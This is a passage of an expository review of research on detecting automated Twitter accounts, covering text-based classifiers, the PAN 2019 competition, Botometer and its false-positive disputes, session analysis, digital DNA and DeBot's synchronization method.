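| Robot | Updates from a template, such as weather readings or police reports | 53 |
| Cyborg | Borrowed text, such as job advertisements or headlines cut short before a link | 91 |
| Human spammer | Bursts of nearly identical tweets from a real person's account | 103 |

"Cyborg" here mostly means an account that posts borrowed text. The human spammers are closer to the usual meaning, since a person and a program both used each account. One fan had a program repeatedly send a pop musician the same request, ending each tweet with a different number to get past Twitter's spam filter.

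With 400 tweets per account, the classifier caught 90.32% of the automated accounts and wrongly flagged 36 of the 752 humans (4.79%). About 86% of the accounts it flagged were automated. The error rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same 1,000 accounts.

The study gives a single detection rate for all three kinds, but its other results suggest that human spammers were the hardest to catch. Most of their tweets look human because a person wrote them, so the classifier misses the account if the sample leaves out the burst of spam. When the researchers drew 100 random samples of tweets from each account, the decay parameter was stable for people but varied widely for spammers.

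The classifier was nearly as accurate with 50 tweets per account as with 500, and the extra tweets mainly helped with spammers. Each measure alone had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.91, depending on the number of tweets, and all three together did best. The new-word measure and dissimilarity did equally well when combined with links. The new-word measure requires much less computation, because dissimilarity compares every pair of tweets, and 400 tweets make 79,800 pairs.

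As in the study by Chu and colleagues, the evaluators who labeled the accounts and the classifier used some of the same clues. The evaluators looked for structured, repetitive messages, and the classifier measured similar traits through dissimilarity and the rate of new words. The evaluators would probably have labeled a bot with varied tweets as human.

Clark and colleagues also tried the method on data from a "honeypot" experiment, in which another team had set up fake accounts and labeled their followers as bots. The method caught 86% of the bots but also flagged 22% of the humans. The researchers blamed the labels, since the "legitimate" users were accounts that Twitter had not suspended, and some of those were permitted bots. When they relabeled 1,000 of the accounts by hand, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96. The original labels were clearly poor, but part of the gain may have come from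 the evaluators and the classifier again relying on the same clues.

### The PAN 2019 competition

PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, ran a larger test in 2019. The 56 teams had to tell bots from humans and identify the gender of the human authors (Rangel and Rosso, 2019, *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019*). Each account consisted of 100 tweets, without timestamps or profile information. There were 6,760 accounts in English and 4,800 in Spanish, half of them bots. Teams submitted their software, and the organizers ran it on test accounts the teams had not seen.

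The organizers took bots from older datasets and looked for new ones with searches such as "I'm a bot", so many of the bots were not hiding that they were automated. The organizers also kept an account only if at least two annotators agreed on how to classify it. Both choices made the test easier than detecting bots on Twitter itself.

The best accuracy was 95.95% in English and 93.33% in Spanish. The winning English system was a random forest that used word counts and simple measures such as tweet length, the number of capital letters, links and mentions, and the share of retweets. The winning Spanish system used short sequences of characters and words with a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the best boundary between two classes.

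Even simpler methods came close. One of the organizers' baselines, a random forest using counts of the 200 most frequent words, reached 93.56% in English. Another, using counts of 500 five-character sequences, reached 93.60%, and only four teams beat it. One team used BERT, a far more complex neural language model, and got 93.33%. Counting 200 words worked about as well, so detecting these bots can hardly require understanding their tweets.

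The competition tested more than wording. Retweets begin with "RT" and mentions with "@", so the text also shows whether an account mostly repeats others or talks to them, and the winning entry for English used both signals.

Rangel and Rosso also divided the bots into four types, which they kept from the teams. The table gives the share of each type that the median system mistook for humans:

| Type of bot | What it posts | English | Spanish |
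|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Earthquake reports, job offers and other fixed formats | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Feed | News or retweets on one topic | 21.2% | 8.1% |
| Quote | Lines from books, songs or famous people, and jokes | 9.0% | 19.6% |
| Advanced | Text from more elaborate generators | 24.4% | 23.0% |

Template bots were easy to detect in both languages. Feed and quote bots publish sentences that people wrote, so their wording shows fewer signs of automation. Some advanced bots used Markov chains, which choose each word according to what usually follows the words before it. Of 53 English systems, 42 misclassified one such account as human. Its profile said that it was a bot, but the systems could not see the profile.

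Across all English systems, 17.15% of bots were misclassified as human and 7.86% of humans as bots. In Spanish, both rates were about 14%. The systems most often flagged people who mainly shared news, and they flagged men more often than women in both languages. Of the 42 Spanish systems, 35 classified the account of Francisco Rangel, an organizer of the competition, as a bot. Rangel had also written a bot that posted marketing tweets in English and posed as a person, and at most 13 of 53 systems classified it as human.

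### Lexical richness

Counting frequent words shows which words an account uses. Linguists also measure how rich a text's vocabulary is, and Inuwa-Dutse, Bello and Korkontzelos (2018), in *Lexical Analysis of Automated Accounts on Twitter*, tested whether this separates bots from humans. They used four measures:

- **Type-token ratio:** the number of different words in a tweet divided by its total number of words.
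- **Lexical diversity:** the share of a tweet's words that remain after removing links, mentions and common words such as "the".
- **Contractions:** the average use of forms such as "don't".
- **Emoticons:** the average use of symbols such as a smiley.

The researchers calculated the type-token ratio within each tweet, so it can't detect an account that reuses a template. Every Leeds tweet contains five words, all different, and gets the maximum score of 1, even though the bot repeats itself all day. Calculating the ratio over all of an account's tweets would reveal the repetition, but the ratio would also fall as any account posted more, so accounts would need samples of equal length.

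A random forest using only these four measures was right about two-thirds of the time on two existing datasets, where guessing would be right roughly half the time. On a third dataset, which the team collected itself, it reached 86%. The humans in that dataset were 100 people who had exchanged messages with organizations such as universities. The 100 bots were accounts that an existing detector flagged and annotators then checked, partly by whether links or hashtags made up more than 70% of the content. An account full of links automatically has low lexical diversity, so the way the team chose its bots probably explains some of the higher accuracy.

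Adding the four lexical measures to account features such as age and tweet frequency raised the AUC on one of the older datasets from 0.71 to 0.95. The gain is surprisingly large, since the lexical measures alone reached only about 0.67 there.

Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues found that bots used more emoticons than people in every dataset, contrary to their expectations. People had higher lexical diversity in the researchers' own dataset, as expected, but among accounts with very large followings, the bots scored higher. They thought this was because such accounts belonged to organizations like the BBC, which post about many subjects.

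### Bot and human language across seven events

Ng and Carley compared the language of bots and humans in about 5 billion tweets from some 200 million users. The tweets came from 2018 to 2021 and concerned seven events, including elections, the coronavirus pandemic and the film *Black Panther*. A program counted words from dictionaries of, for example, pronouns and abusive terms. These are some of the averages per tweet:

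| | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Positive words | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Negative words | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Abusive terms | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Hashtags | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Links | 0.18 | 0.20 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but with 200 million users almost any difference would be. People used one more first-person pronoun than bots in every 50 tweets, a difference too small to help in judging a single account. According to the abstract, bots use more positive terms than people, but in the detailed figures they use fewer.

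Humans also posted slightly more links than bots, whereas bots posted more than three times as many links as humans in the 2009 data of Chu and colleagues. Other differences changed direction depending on the event. Humans generally used more emotional words than bots, but bots used more in the American and Canadian elections.

Ng and Carley conclude that bots have a more limited vocabulary than humans, but their evidence doesn't support this. They counted words about family, gender, politics, race or nationality, and religion. By their formula, the negative percentages they report mean bots used more of these words than humans did. In any case, the number of words about a topic doesn't show how many different words an account uses.

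A more basic problem is that nobody checked by hand which of the 200 million users were bots. Ng and Carley used BotHunter, a detector that scores accounts from their profile and activity data, and counted every account with a score above 0.7 as a bot. Any feature that raises the score will be more common among the accounts labelled as bots, so the detector may have created some of the differences. Bots that resemble people closely enough to score below 0.7 were counted as humans.

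Removing retweets from the data for two films changed the results only slightly, so bots repeating what others wrote does not fully explain the differences. The researchers also found a similar pattern in about 7 million Telegram messages about the pandemic, which is some evidence that text measures can work on more than one platform.

### Repetition as a sign of automation

Text-only detectors depend on automation leaving a trace in the wording, usually repetition or a narrow vocabulary. Template bots leave this trace because their operators write a sentence once and have a program fill in the blanks. The trace is weaker when a bot copies from many sources, and a language model can remove it by wording each post differently.

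Repetition is also better evidence of how someone composed a post than of how it reached Twitter. A person can write 50 original tweets on Sunday and have a program publish them during the week, and the text will look human because a person wrote it. Someone else may press the share button under 50 news articles and produce the same kind of headlines and links as a feed bot. A classifier that uses only the text will probably get both accounts wrong if its task is to find automated posting.

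## Wording and timing together: Botometer

A detector that measures timing as well as wording could avoid some of these mistakes. The best-known detector of this kind is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University opened to the public in May 2014 as BotOrNot. It had handled more than a million requests by early 2016, according to *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016). It became the most popular bot detector in the social sciences, so its errors affected many published estimates of how many bots took part in debates about elections and other topics.

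### How Botometer scores an account

When a user entered an account's name, the program asked Twitter for the account's 200 latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. In the version that Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, describe, it turned this material into 1,150 features in six classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| User | Account age, length of the user name, follower counts, tweets per hour |
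| Friends | Age, popularity and languages of the accounts that it retweets or mentions, or that retweet or mention it |
| Network | Size and density of its retweet, mention and hashtag networks |
| Timing | Gaps between successive tweets, retweets and mentions |
| Content and language | Words per tweet, entropy of words, frequency of verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech |
| Sentiment | Happiness, emotional intensity, emoticons |

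The program computes eight statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation and entropy, for each of the three kinds of gap. These 24 timing features make up about 2% of the total. The paper's text also mentions average posting rates under timing, but its full list puts tweets per hour in the user class, along with account age. Botometer's timing class therefore mostly measures continuity, while its user class covers frequency and duration.

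A random forest then classifies the account, and the score is the share of trees that label it a bot. If 62 of 100 trees do so, the score is 0.62. Six more forests, each trained on one class of features, produce separate sub-scores.

Many users took a score of 0.62 to mean a 62% chance that the account was a bot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, a chapter by the tool's developers, call this misreading very common. The developers changed the website to a scale from 0 to 5, and in version 3 they added a "complete automation probability", which they calculate with Bayes' theorem:

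P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

The developers set P(bot), the share of all accounts that are bots, at 15%. If a score is eight times as common among bots as among people, an account with that score has a 59% chance of being a bot when 15% of accounts are bots, but a 30% chance when only 5% are. A researcher who wants to use these probabilities to find out how common bots are must therefore first assume a value for P(bot).

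### Which features did most

Varol's team first trained the system on about 15,000 bots caught with honeypots and 16,000 human accounts. With all six feature classes, it reached an AUC of 0.95 in cross-validation. The team then trained a classifier on each class alone. User features did best, content features also exceeded 0.9, and the other four classes, including timing, exceeded 0.8. The team gives no separate figure for timing, so it could have ranked anywhere from third to last.

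Combining all the feature classes added less than 0.05 to the AUC of the best single class. The ten most useful features were enough to reach an AUC of 0.9. Many of the others, especially those for content and sentiment, were redundant.

This is weak evidence that wording identifies bots better than activity does, because the best-performing class included account age and tweets per hour, and nobody reported how it performed without them. *Exploring social bots* (Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) labels account age and average tweets per day "temporal", which would move two of Botometer's user features into the timing class.

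The useful features also depend on the kind of bot. Version 4, released in 2020, has a separate forest for each kind, and the 2023 chapter by Yang and colleagues lists the five most informative features for three of them. For traditional spambots, the most informative was the variation in adjective use. For social spambots, which imitate ordinary users, it was the entropy of emotional intensity. Fake followers, which customers buy to look popular, stood out most for following many accounts while having few followers, and second for the standard deviation of the time between their tweets. No timing feature was in the top five for either kind of spambot.

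### Newer bots and the estimate of 9% to 15%

The honeypot bots were several years old, so Varol's team also collected about 14 million English-language accounts that had tweeted at least 90 times in the three months from October 2015. The researchers and four volunteers labeled 3,000 of these by hand, 300 from each tenth of the score range, and discarded those they could not decide on. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of the accounts they both judged.

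| Accounts used for training | Accounts used for testing | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Honeypot | 0.95 |
| Honeypot | Newly labeled | 0.85 |
| Newly labeled | Newly labeled | 0.89 |
| Both | Both | 0.94 |

The newer bots were harder to detect. Scores clustered around 0.9 for honeypot bots, 0.6 for newer bots, and 0.1 for people in both datasets. Varol and colleagues treat the 0.94 on the merged test accounts as proof that retraining restored the system's accuracy, but those accounts included the old bots, which were easier to detect. On newer accounts alone, the gain may have been closer to the rise from 0.85 to 0.89.

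The researchers then ran the system on all 14 million accounts. For each version of the classifier, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labeled accounts and counted every account above it as a bot. The version trained only on honeypot accounts gave 9%, and the one trained only on newly labeled accounts gave 15%. The range of 9% to 15% reflects the choice of training data, not a margin of error. It applies only to active accounts in English, though later authors often quoted it for Twitter as a whole. Twitter's own estimate in 2014 was 5% to 8.5%.

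The false positive rate makes the estimate doubtful. In the extended dataset, the classifier flagged 15% of people as bots and missed 11% of bots. With that false positive rate, it would label 15% of accounts as bots on a platform that had none. The false positive rate among ordinary users was probably lower, because the hand-labeled sample contained a large share of doubtful accounts, but the study did not measure it. Varol and colleagues thought that even an estimate of 15% bots might be too low, since convincing bots could have fooled the annotators. The developers later used the 15% estimate as P(bot) in version 3, so that version's probabilities depend on a figure produced by an earlier version of the tool.

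### Cheaper features

Fetching 200 tweets and 100 mentions for every account is slow. Two studies tested whether a detector could do as well with less.

De Nicola, Petrocchi and Pratelli (2025), in *On the efficacy of old features for the detection of new bots*, compared four kinds of evidence on six datasets, using data they downloaded in July 2020. The first was the automation probability from Botometer version 3. The second was profile features, such as account age, follower counts and whether the profile had a picture. The third, the "timeline" set, consisted of the shares of tweets with a hashtag, a link or a mention, and the share of retweets. The fourth was the posting client, measured as the share of tweets sent from programs other than Twitter's own.

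Some datasets contained only bots or only people, so the researchers combined the six into five tests. These are the AUCs for a random forest:

| Bots and people in the test | Botometer | Profile | Timeline | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots, celebrities | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Self-declared bots, verified users | 0.918 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.973 |
| Purchased fake followers, verified users | 0.885 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.600 |
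| Accounts tweeting about shares | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.863 | 0.643 |
| Italian accounts that retweet heavily | 0.571 | 0.841 | 0.869 | 0.543 |

The profile and timeline features beat Botometer in every test. The posting client, one of the best signals in the 2009 data of Chu and colleagues, worked only for bots that did not hide that they were bots. It was nearly useless against fake followers because they did not tweet from third-party programs.

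The comparison was uneven, though. De Nicola and colleagues tested the profile and timeline classifiers by cross-validation, so these could learn the habits of the particular bots in each dataset. Botometer's score came from a classifier already trained, mostly on other accounts. The study also left out accounts with fewer than 400 tweets, which removed 482 of the 699 fake followers that still existed.

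The name "timeline" is also misleading, because all four features measure what the tweets contain and none uses a timestamp. The study didn't measure the gaps between posts, so its results don't show whether timing would have done better or worse.

Botometer's developers ran a similar test in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019), using 20 features from the profile record that Twitter attaches to every tweet. These features include follower counts, tweets per day since the account opened, the number of digits in the user name, and how likely its letter pairs are in real names. Within Twitter's limits, a researcher could look up 8.6 million such records a day, about 200 times the number of accounts that Botometer could process.

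The researchers did not use account age as a separate feature because it partly reflected when each dataset was collected and including it lowered accuracy. They still used age to calculate rates, such as tweets or new followers per day.

They tried 247 combinations of training datasets and picked the best. The table compares the AUCs of Botometer with those of the 20 features, first trained on the same eight datasets as Botometer and then on the five that worked best:

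| Test accounts | Botometer | 20 features, same training data | 20 features, selected training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified users | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Accounts from the 2018 US midterm elections | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Accounts labeled by four students | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Italian accounts that retweet heavily | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The small model did worse than Botometer on all four datasets when both were trained on the same data, but it matched or beat Botometer on three of them when trained on selected data. The improvement therefore came from dropping datasets whose labels conflicted with the rest, and Botometer might also have gained from this. The small model's result is also slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues used its performance on these four datasets to help select it.

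The extra information in Botometer made a clear difference for heavy retweeters. It also seems to help with the accounts that Varol's team labeled by hand. *BotSSCL* (2024) presents a newer detector and reports that it performed best on these accounts when it used the text and timing of tweets as well as profile data. Its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was then 80%. The detector added text, timing and other tweet data all at once, so this score doesn't show how much each contributed.

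The 20-feature model became BotometerLite, which the developers released alongside version 4. Because each tweet includes a copy of the account's profile at the time, BotometerLite can also score accounts in old collections of tweets.

### The dispute over false positives

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) recorded daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts from March to June 2019. They chose mostly easy cases: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and bots that usually identified themselves as bots. They also included the accounts that Varol's team had labeled.

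Botometer separated the American politicians from the bots with an AUC of 0.93. When the researchers replaced the American politicians with German ones and kept the same bots, the AUC fell to 0.77. Language is one likely reason. Another is inactivity, since most of the German politicians whom Botometer misclassified had hardly tweeted.

The researchers then resampled their data so that 15% of accounts were bots, and flagged every account that scored above 0.76, an unusually strict threshold that Keller and Klinger had used in their study of Germany's 2017 election. Of the flagged accounts, 41% belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. In a sample of 100,000 accounts, it would flag about 3,000 bots and 2,100 people. Those 2,100 would be only about 2.5% of the people in the sample.

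Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Botometer uses an account's latest tweets and mentions, and for a busy account these can be almost entirely new within days. A study that collects scores on a single day may therefore be impossible to repeat.

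The developers replied that some of the German politicians might really have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found one such case, an account that automatically repeated its owner's Facebook posts.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in research. They first repeated Keller and Klinger's study of people who followed German political parties, which had found 9.9% bots in 2017. In May 2019, with the same threshold, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They read the tweets of every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, and looked for unusual timing, but found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, and the researchers found that any new account with a single tweet scored close to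 the maximum. Such an account has no gaps between tweets to measure and almost no text, so Botometer had little to base a score on except an empty profile.

Their other sample came from a study by Dunn and colleagues, who had counted 197,971 bots among some 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of these. Eleven no longer existed, and 116 of the other 121 belonged to people or organizations and had no signs of automation. These 116 included a pediatrician in California and the kidney department of the University of Nebraska's medical center. The remaining five were at least partly automated, such as a feed of research jobs, but none spread criticism of vaccines.

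Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they put their best guess for bots among the German followers at zero. A sample of 109 with no bots is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%, or more than 7,000 of the flagged accounts. Bots that could fool a careful reader would have been counted as people, and some of the 11 missing vaccine accounts may have been bots that Twitter removed. Even if all 11 were bots, 88% of the 132 flagged accounts would still have been human.

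Bots made up 59% of flagged accounts in one of the two critical studies and 4% or less in the other. Differences in the share of bots between the samples can explain most of this gap. If 1% of accounts were bots instead of 15%, only about 8% of flagged accounts would be bots at the error rates that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured.

Gallwitz and Kreil also object to the usual way of counting bots, which is to choose a threshold and report the share of accounts above it. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 would have raised their figure for German followers from 51.8% to 67%. Researchers can get almost any result by changing the threshold, and those who expect many bots may choose a lower one.

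In their 2023 chapter, Botometer's developers, Yang and colleagues, advise against using a single arbitrary threshold. They recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores in two groups, such as the followers of two politicians. If a yes-or-no answer is unavoidable, they recommend repeating the analysis with several thresholds. For high accuracy, they recommend that researchers label accounts from their own topic and train a new classifier.

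Comparing score distributions solves only part of the problem. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that these distributions could differ between groups with the same share of bots, and even between groups made up entirely of people. If one politician's followers tweet less than another's or write in a different language, their scores may be higher for that reason alone.

Version 4 performed better, and Botometer's website began to warn users about scores for inactive accounts. The developers had also added Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's politicians and bots to the training data, so good results on those accounts are no longer good evidence of how Botometer performs on others. Gallwitz and Kreil found that, at a threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 47% of the US Congress members on Twitter as bots in April 2018 and 0.4% in May 2019, possibly because the developers had meanwhile used them, too, as examples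 of humans.

The evidence supports using Botometer to pick out accounts for a person to examine, but not counting every account above a threshold as a bot without checking any, as many studies have done.

### The end of free data

Botometer always depended on the data Twitter chose to share. In 2019, for example, Twitter stopped supplying a field that showed whether an account had location sharing switched on, which had been useful for detecting bots.

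The larger change came in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Until then, according to Michigan Public (2023), many API users could download up to two million recent tweets a month for free, and academic institutions could download unlimited amounts from the archive. An opinion article in The Hill put the new price at up to $42,000 a month for the same data or less. Kai-Cheng Yang, who led Botometer's development, warned in Tech Policy Press' *Twitter API changes set to disrupt public interest research* that even a very low price would force the team to close its tools or charge for them. Botometer's website carried a notice, quoted in *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023), that the tool would probably stop working soon.

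The tool is still available in a reduced form called Botometer X. According to the catalog entry for Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, Botometer X provides archived scores and can calculate new ones from data the user supplies. Anyone who wants a current score must therefore first get the account's data from X. An archived score describes the account only as it was when the score was calculated, and the daily records from 2019 show that a verdict could change within three months.

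## Continuity of activity: posting sessions and sequences of actions

Botometer's timing features describe the gaps between an account's posts, but not how its behavior changes while it is active. A person who opens Twitter may post something, read for a while and then answer a few people. Nothing in a simple scheduler would make it behave differently at its twentieth post than at its first. Pozzana and Ferrara tested whether this difference appears in Twitter data in *Measuring Bot and Human Behavioral Dynamics* (2020). Their 2018 preprint of the same title includes some details missing from the article.

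### Cutting a timeline into sessions

A session is a series of posts without a long break. Pozzana and Ferrara started a new session whenever an account posted after at least 60 minutes of silence. Suppose someone posts at 9:00, 9:10, 9:50, 11:00 and 11:05. The 70-minute gap after 9:50 splits these posts into a session of three and a session of two, and the 11:05 post is the second in its session.

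A fixed limit on the gap between posts in a session gives odd results for bots that post on a timer. With a 60-minute limit, a bot that posts every 60 minutes starts a new session with each post, while one that posts every 59 minutes has a single session that never ends. According to the preprint, limits of 10, 15 and 30 minutes gave the same general trends.

The main dataset contained more than 16 million tweets by over 2 million users, from April 25 to May 7, 2017, just before the second round of the French presidential election. Nobody had labeled these users by hand, so the researchers fetched Botometer scores for about 380,000 accounts that had posted at least five of the tweets. They counted the top 5%, which scored above 0.53, as bots and accounts that scored below 0.4 as humans. This gave them about 19,000 bots and 290,000 humans.

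Pozzana and Ferrara reasonably argued that Botometer's labels could not have created differences within sessions, because Botometer does not use sessions. Some of the 19,000 "bots" were probably people, given Botometer's record of false positives, but such mistakes would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

Their second dataset came from *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* by Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017). It contains about 3,500 people and 5,000 bots from three spam campaigns, all labeled by hand.

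Bots and people both posted in bursts separated by long silences. Pozzana and Ferrara explain that newer bots draw their waiting times between posts from human-like distributions to avoid detection. Gaps of exactly 10, 15 or 30 minutes were common in both groups, but much more so among bots.

### How people's posts changed during a session

The researchers compared only sessions of 20 to 25 posts. If they had included shorter sessions, the later positions would have contained posts only from people who post a lot at a time, and the averages would have changed for that reason alone. Less than 1% of sessions in either dataset fell in this range, so the results describe unusually long sessions.

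In the French data, people retweeted more as a session went on, with the steepest rise over the first two or three posts. Among their posts that weren't retweets, the share of replies and the number of mentions also rose. Both also rose in the hand-labeled data. The share of replies climbed quickly over the first five or six posts and then settled around half. People's posts became shorter in the French data, not counting links, mentions and hashtags, but stayed the same length in the hand-labeled data. Bots showed no clear trend in any of these measures.

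These trends are averages over thousands of sessions. A person's replies may fall anywhere in a session of 20 posts, so a single session without a rise in replies is weak evidence that the account is a bot.

Pozzana and Ferrara suggested two explanations, which could both be true, but tested neither. As people tire, they may choose something easier than composing a post, such as retweeting. They also see more posts the longer they stay online, so they have more to respond to.

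Conversation explains the results somewhat better than fatigue does. In the hand-labeled data, people replied more without writing shorter posts, whereas tired people would probably write less. Posts did get shorter in the French data, but fatigue may not be the cause, because replies are often short and the share of replies was rising. Comparing replies only with other replies would have helped to separate the two effects, but the researchers averaged replies together with all other original posts.

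The cause affects how easily a bot could copy the pattern. A bot doesn't get tired, but one that answers everybody who writes to it will also reply more once a conversation starts. If conversation is the main cause, an operator could reproduce much of the human trend just by letting the bot reply.

### The AUC with and without session features

Pozzana and Ferrara then trained classifiers to predict whether a bot or a person had posted each tweet in the hand-labeled data. Six features described the tweet: whether it was a retweet, whether it was a reply, its length, and its numbers of mentions, hashtags and links. Three more described its session: the session's ID number, the tweet's position in the session and the session's length.

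Adding the session features, to bring the total to nine features, raised the AUC from 83% to 97% for three of the four algorithms, but only from 80% to 84% for the fourth.

The preprint gives a reason to distrust the 97%. In cross-validation, the average AUC with session features was between 81% and 86%, depending on the algorithm. The researchers got the 97% by taking the best of the ten classifiers that each algorithm had produced and running it on the whole dataset, including the nine-tenths it had been trained on. The article gives the same figures but presents them as cross-validation results.

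The researchers obtained the 83% in the same way, but the comparison is still doubtful because session features make it easier for a classifier to memorize the training data. It could learn, for example, that a certain session ID belongs to a bot and then recognize other tweets from that session. The article says the researchers scrambled the IDs in the test data to prevent this, but it does not say whether they kept all tweets from one account in either the training or the test data. For the three best algorithms, 83% to 86% is the more believable result with session features. The preprint gives no comparable average without session features, so the real gain is unknown.

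The gain, whatever its size, may not have come from changes in behavior during a session. The bots in the hand-labeled data had an unusual distribution of session lengths, which Pozzana and Ferrara attributed to the particular spam campaigns. A classifier could use session length to recognize those campaigns without detecting any such change.

The researchers also ran one algorithm on the French tweets, using Botometer's scores as labels. It caught more of the bots' tweets when it used session features. They did not report how many human tweets it flagged, so it may have caught more b
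ots' tweets only because it flagged more tweets of every kind.

Pozzana and Ferrara point out that session analysis might be most useful for cyborgs, because a detector could classify each session separately. For example, it might attribute the morning's headlines to a program and the evening's replies to the owner. Pozzana and Ferrara did not test this on any cyborg accounts.

### Digital DNA

Cresci and colleagues compared the order of actions across accounts, a method they call digital DNA. They introduced it in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) and developed it further in *Social Fingerprinting* (2017).

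A program reads an account's tweets from oldest to newest and writes one letter for each: A for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. Twitter supplied at most 3,200 tweets per account, so the resulting string has at most 3,200 letters. The program then looks for the longest common substring, which is the longest unbroken run of letters that occurs in several accounts' strings.

Suppose that three bots publish two quotations, retweet a client and repeat the cycle, with an occasional reply, while a fourth account belongs to a person. Their last ten actions might be:

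| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| Bot 1 | AATAATAATA |
| Bot 2 | CAATAATAAT |
| Bot 3 | TAATAATAAC |
| Person | CCATCTTACA |

The program finds the longest run that at least two accounts share, then at least three, then all four:

| Accounts sharing the run | Longest run | Length |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | AATAATAAT | 9 |
| At least 3 | AATAATAA | 8 |
| All 4 | AT or TA | 2 |

The length falls by only 1 when the third bot joins but by 6 when the person does. Cresci and colleagues put the boundary at the steepest drop and label the accounts before it as bots. This version needs no labeled accounts, but another version uses them to choose the boundary. The search is also fast because, according to *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019), its running time grows only in proportion to the total length of the strings.

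Digital DNA's strings contain no times, so the method ignores posting frequency and sleep and uses only the order and mix of actions. The result would be the same if the three bots posted at different hours, or if one took a day over what another does in ten minutes. The letters can also stand for other things, such as whether a tweet contains a link, a hashtag or plain text. TRACE-Bot, a later detector for bots that write with language models, uses compressed action sequences.

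### Results on the 2017 spambot data

Cresci and colleagues tested digital DNA on two groups of bots, each mixed with about as many human accounts. The first group consisted of 991 accounts that a marketing firm operated for a Rome mayoral candidate. These accounts had thousands of followers and used stolen photographs. They mostly posted quotations, but they all retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. The second group consisted of 464 accounts that mixed harmless tweets with advertisements for products on Amazon.

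| Method | Candidate's bots: precision | Candidate's bots: recall | Amazon bots: precision | Amazon bots: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA, without labeled examples | 98.2% | 97.2% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94.5% | 94.4% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| BotOrNot (later Botometer) | 47.1% | 20.8% | 63.5% | 95.0% |

Human judges also did badly on the new bots. At least three of 247 paid Twitter users, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, judged each account. The majority verdict was right for 91% of older, simpler spambots and 92% of human accounts, but for only 24% of the new bots. Their convincing profiles evidently made them hard to identify one at a time. BotOrNot nevertheless caught more of the Amazon bots than digital DNA did, so detectors that judge single accounts could find some of the new bots.

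Part of digital DNA's advantage comes from how the researchers labeled the bots. They looked for similarities among the timelines of large groups of accounts, as digital DNA does. An automated account that resembled no other would have been harder for them to recognize, and the absence of such accounts from the data would have made digital DNA look better.

To make sure the accounts were human, the researchers sent strangers a question on Twitter and kept the 3,474 who answered. This also selected people who use replies, so their strings are likely to contain more Cs than those of people who never reply to anyone. A person who only posts photographs would produce an unbroken run of As, and so would a bot that only posts advertisements.

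An experiment in *Social Fingerprinting* suggests that this problem is real. The researchers shuffled each bot's string 1,000 times to test whether bots could escape detection by reordering their tweets. The shared runs became shorter but remained much longer than those of people, because one letter dominated the bots' strings. Much of the signal therefore came from the mix of actions, though their order added to it. The clustering method in the table, which ignores order, also did nearly as well as digital DNA.

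Cresci and colleagues acknowledged that future bots could mix their actions more randomly. They proposed allowing gaps in the shared run of actions, so that small differences between bots would not break it. Allowing gaps would also lengthen the runs that unrelated people share, which might make bots harder to distinguish from people.

### DeBot and synchronized posting

Accounts under one operator may also act at the same moments. DeBot, a detector built at the University of New Mexico, began searching for such accounts in August 2015. It works on the principle that a group of people cannot stay highly synchronized for long (Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, 2017, *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities*).

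DeBot first collected tweets on trending topics. It used a fast approximate comparison to pick out accounts that seemed to act together, and monitored them for several hours. It then calculated the correlation between their activity records, allowing for small delays. A correlation of 1 means that two accounts' activity rises and falls together perfectly. DeBot reported the highly correlated accounts as bots.

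The researchers estimated how likely it is that people would match by chance:

p = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)(1 − 2qⁿ) … (1 − Nqⁿ)

Suppose a platform has a billion users, and each has a 25% chance of acting when another does. The chance of a false match somewhere on the platform is about 35% for 30 consecutive matching posts within an hour, but about 1 in 2.4 million for 40. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore considered 40 matches enough to call both accounts bots.

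The calculation assumes that users act independently, which they don't during a football match or an election debate. If a shared event raised q to 0.5, the expected number of pairs matching 40 times among a billion users would be about 450,000. The real number would be far lower, since few people post 40 times in an hour and a billion users do not all follow one event. Still, the near-zero false-positive rate the researchers report depends heavily on that assumption.

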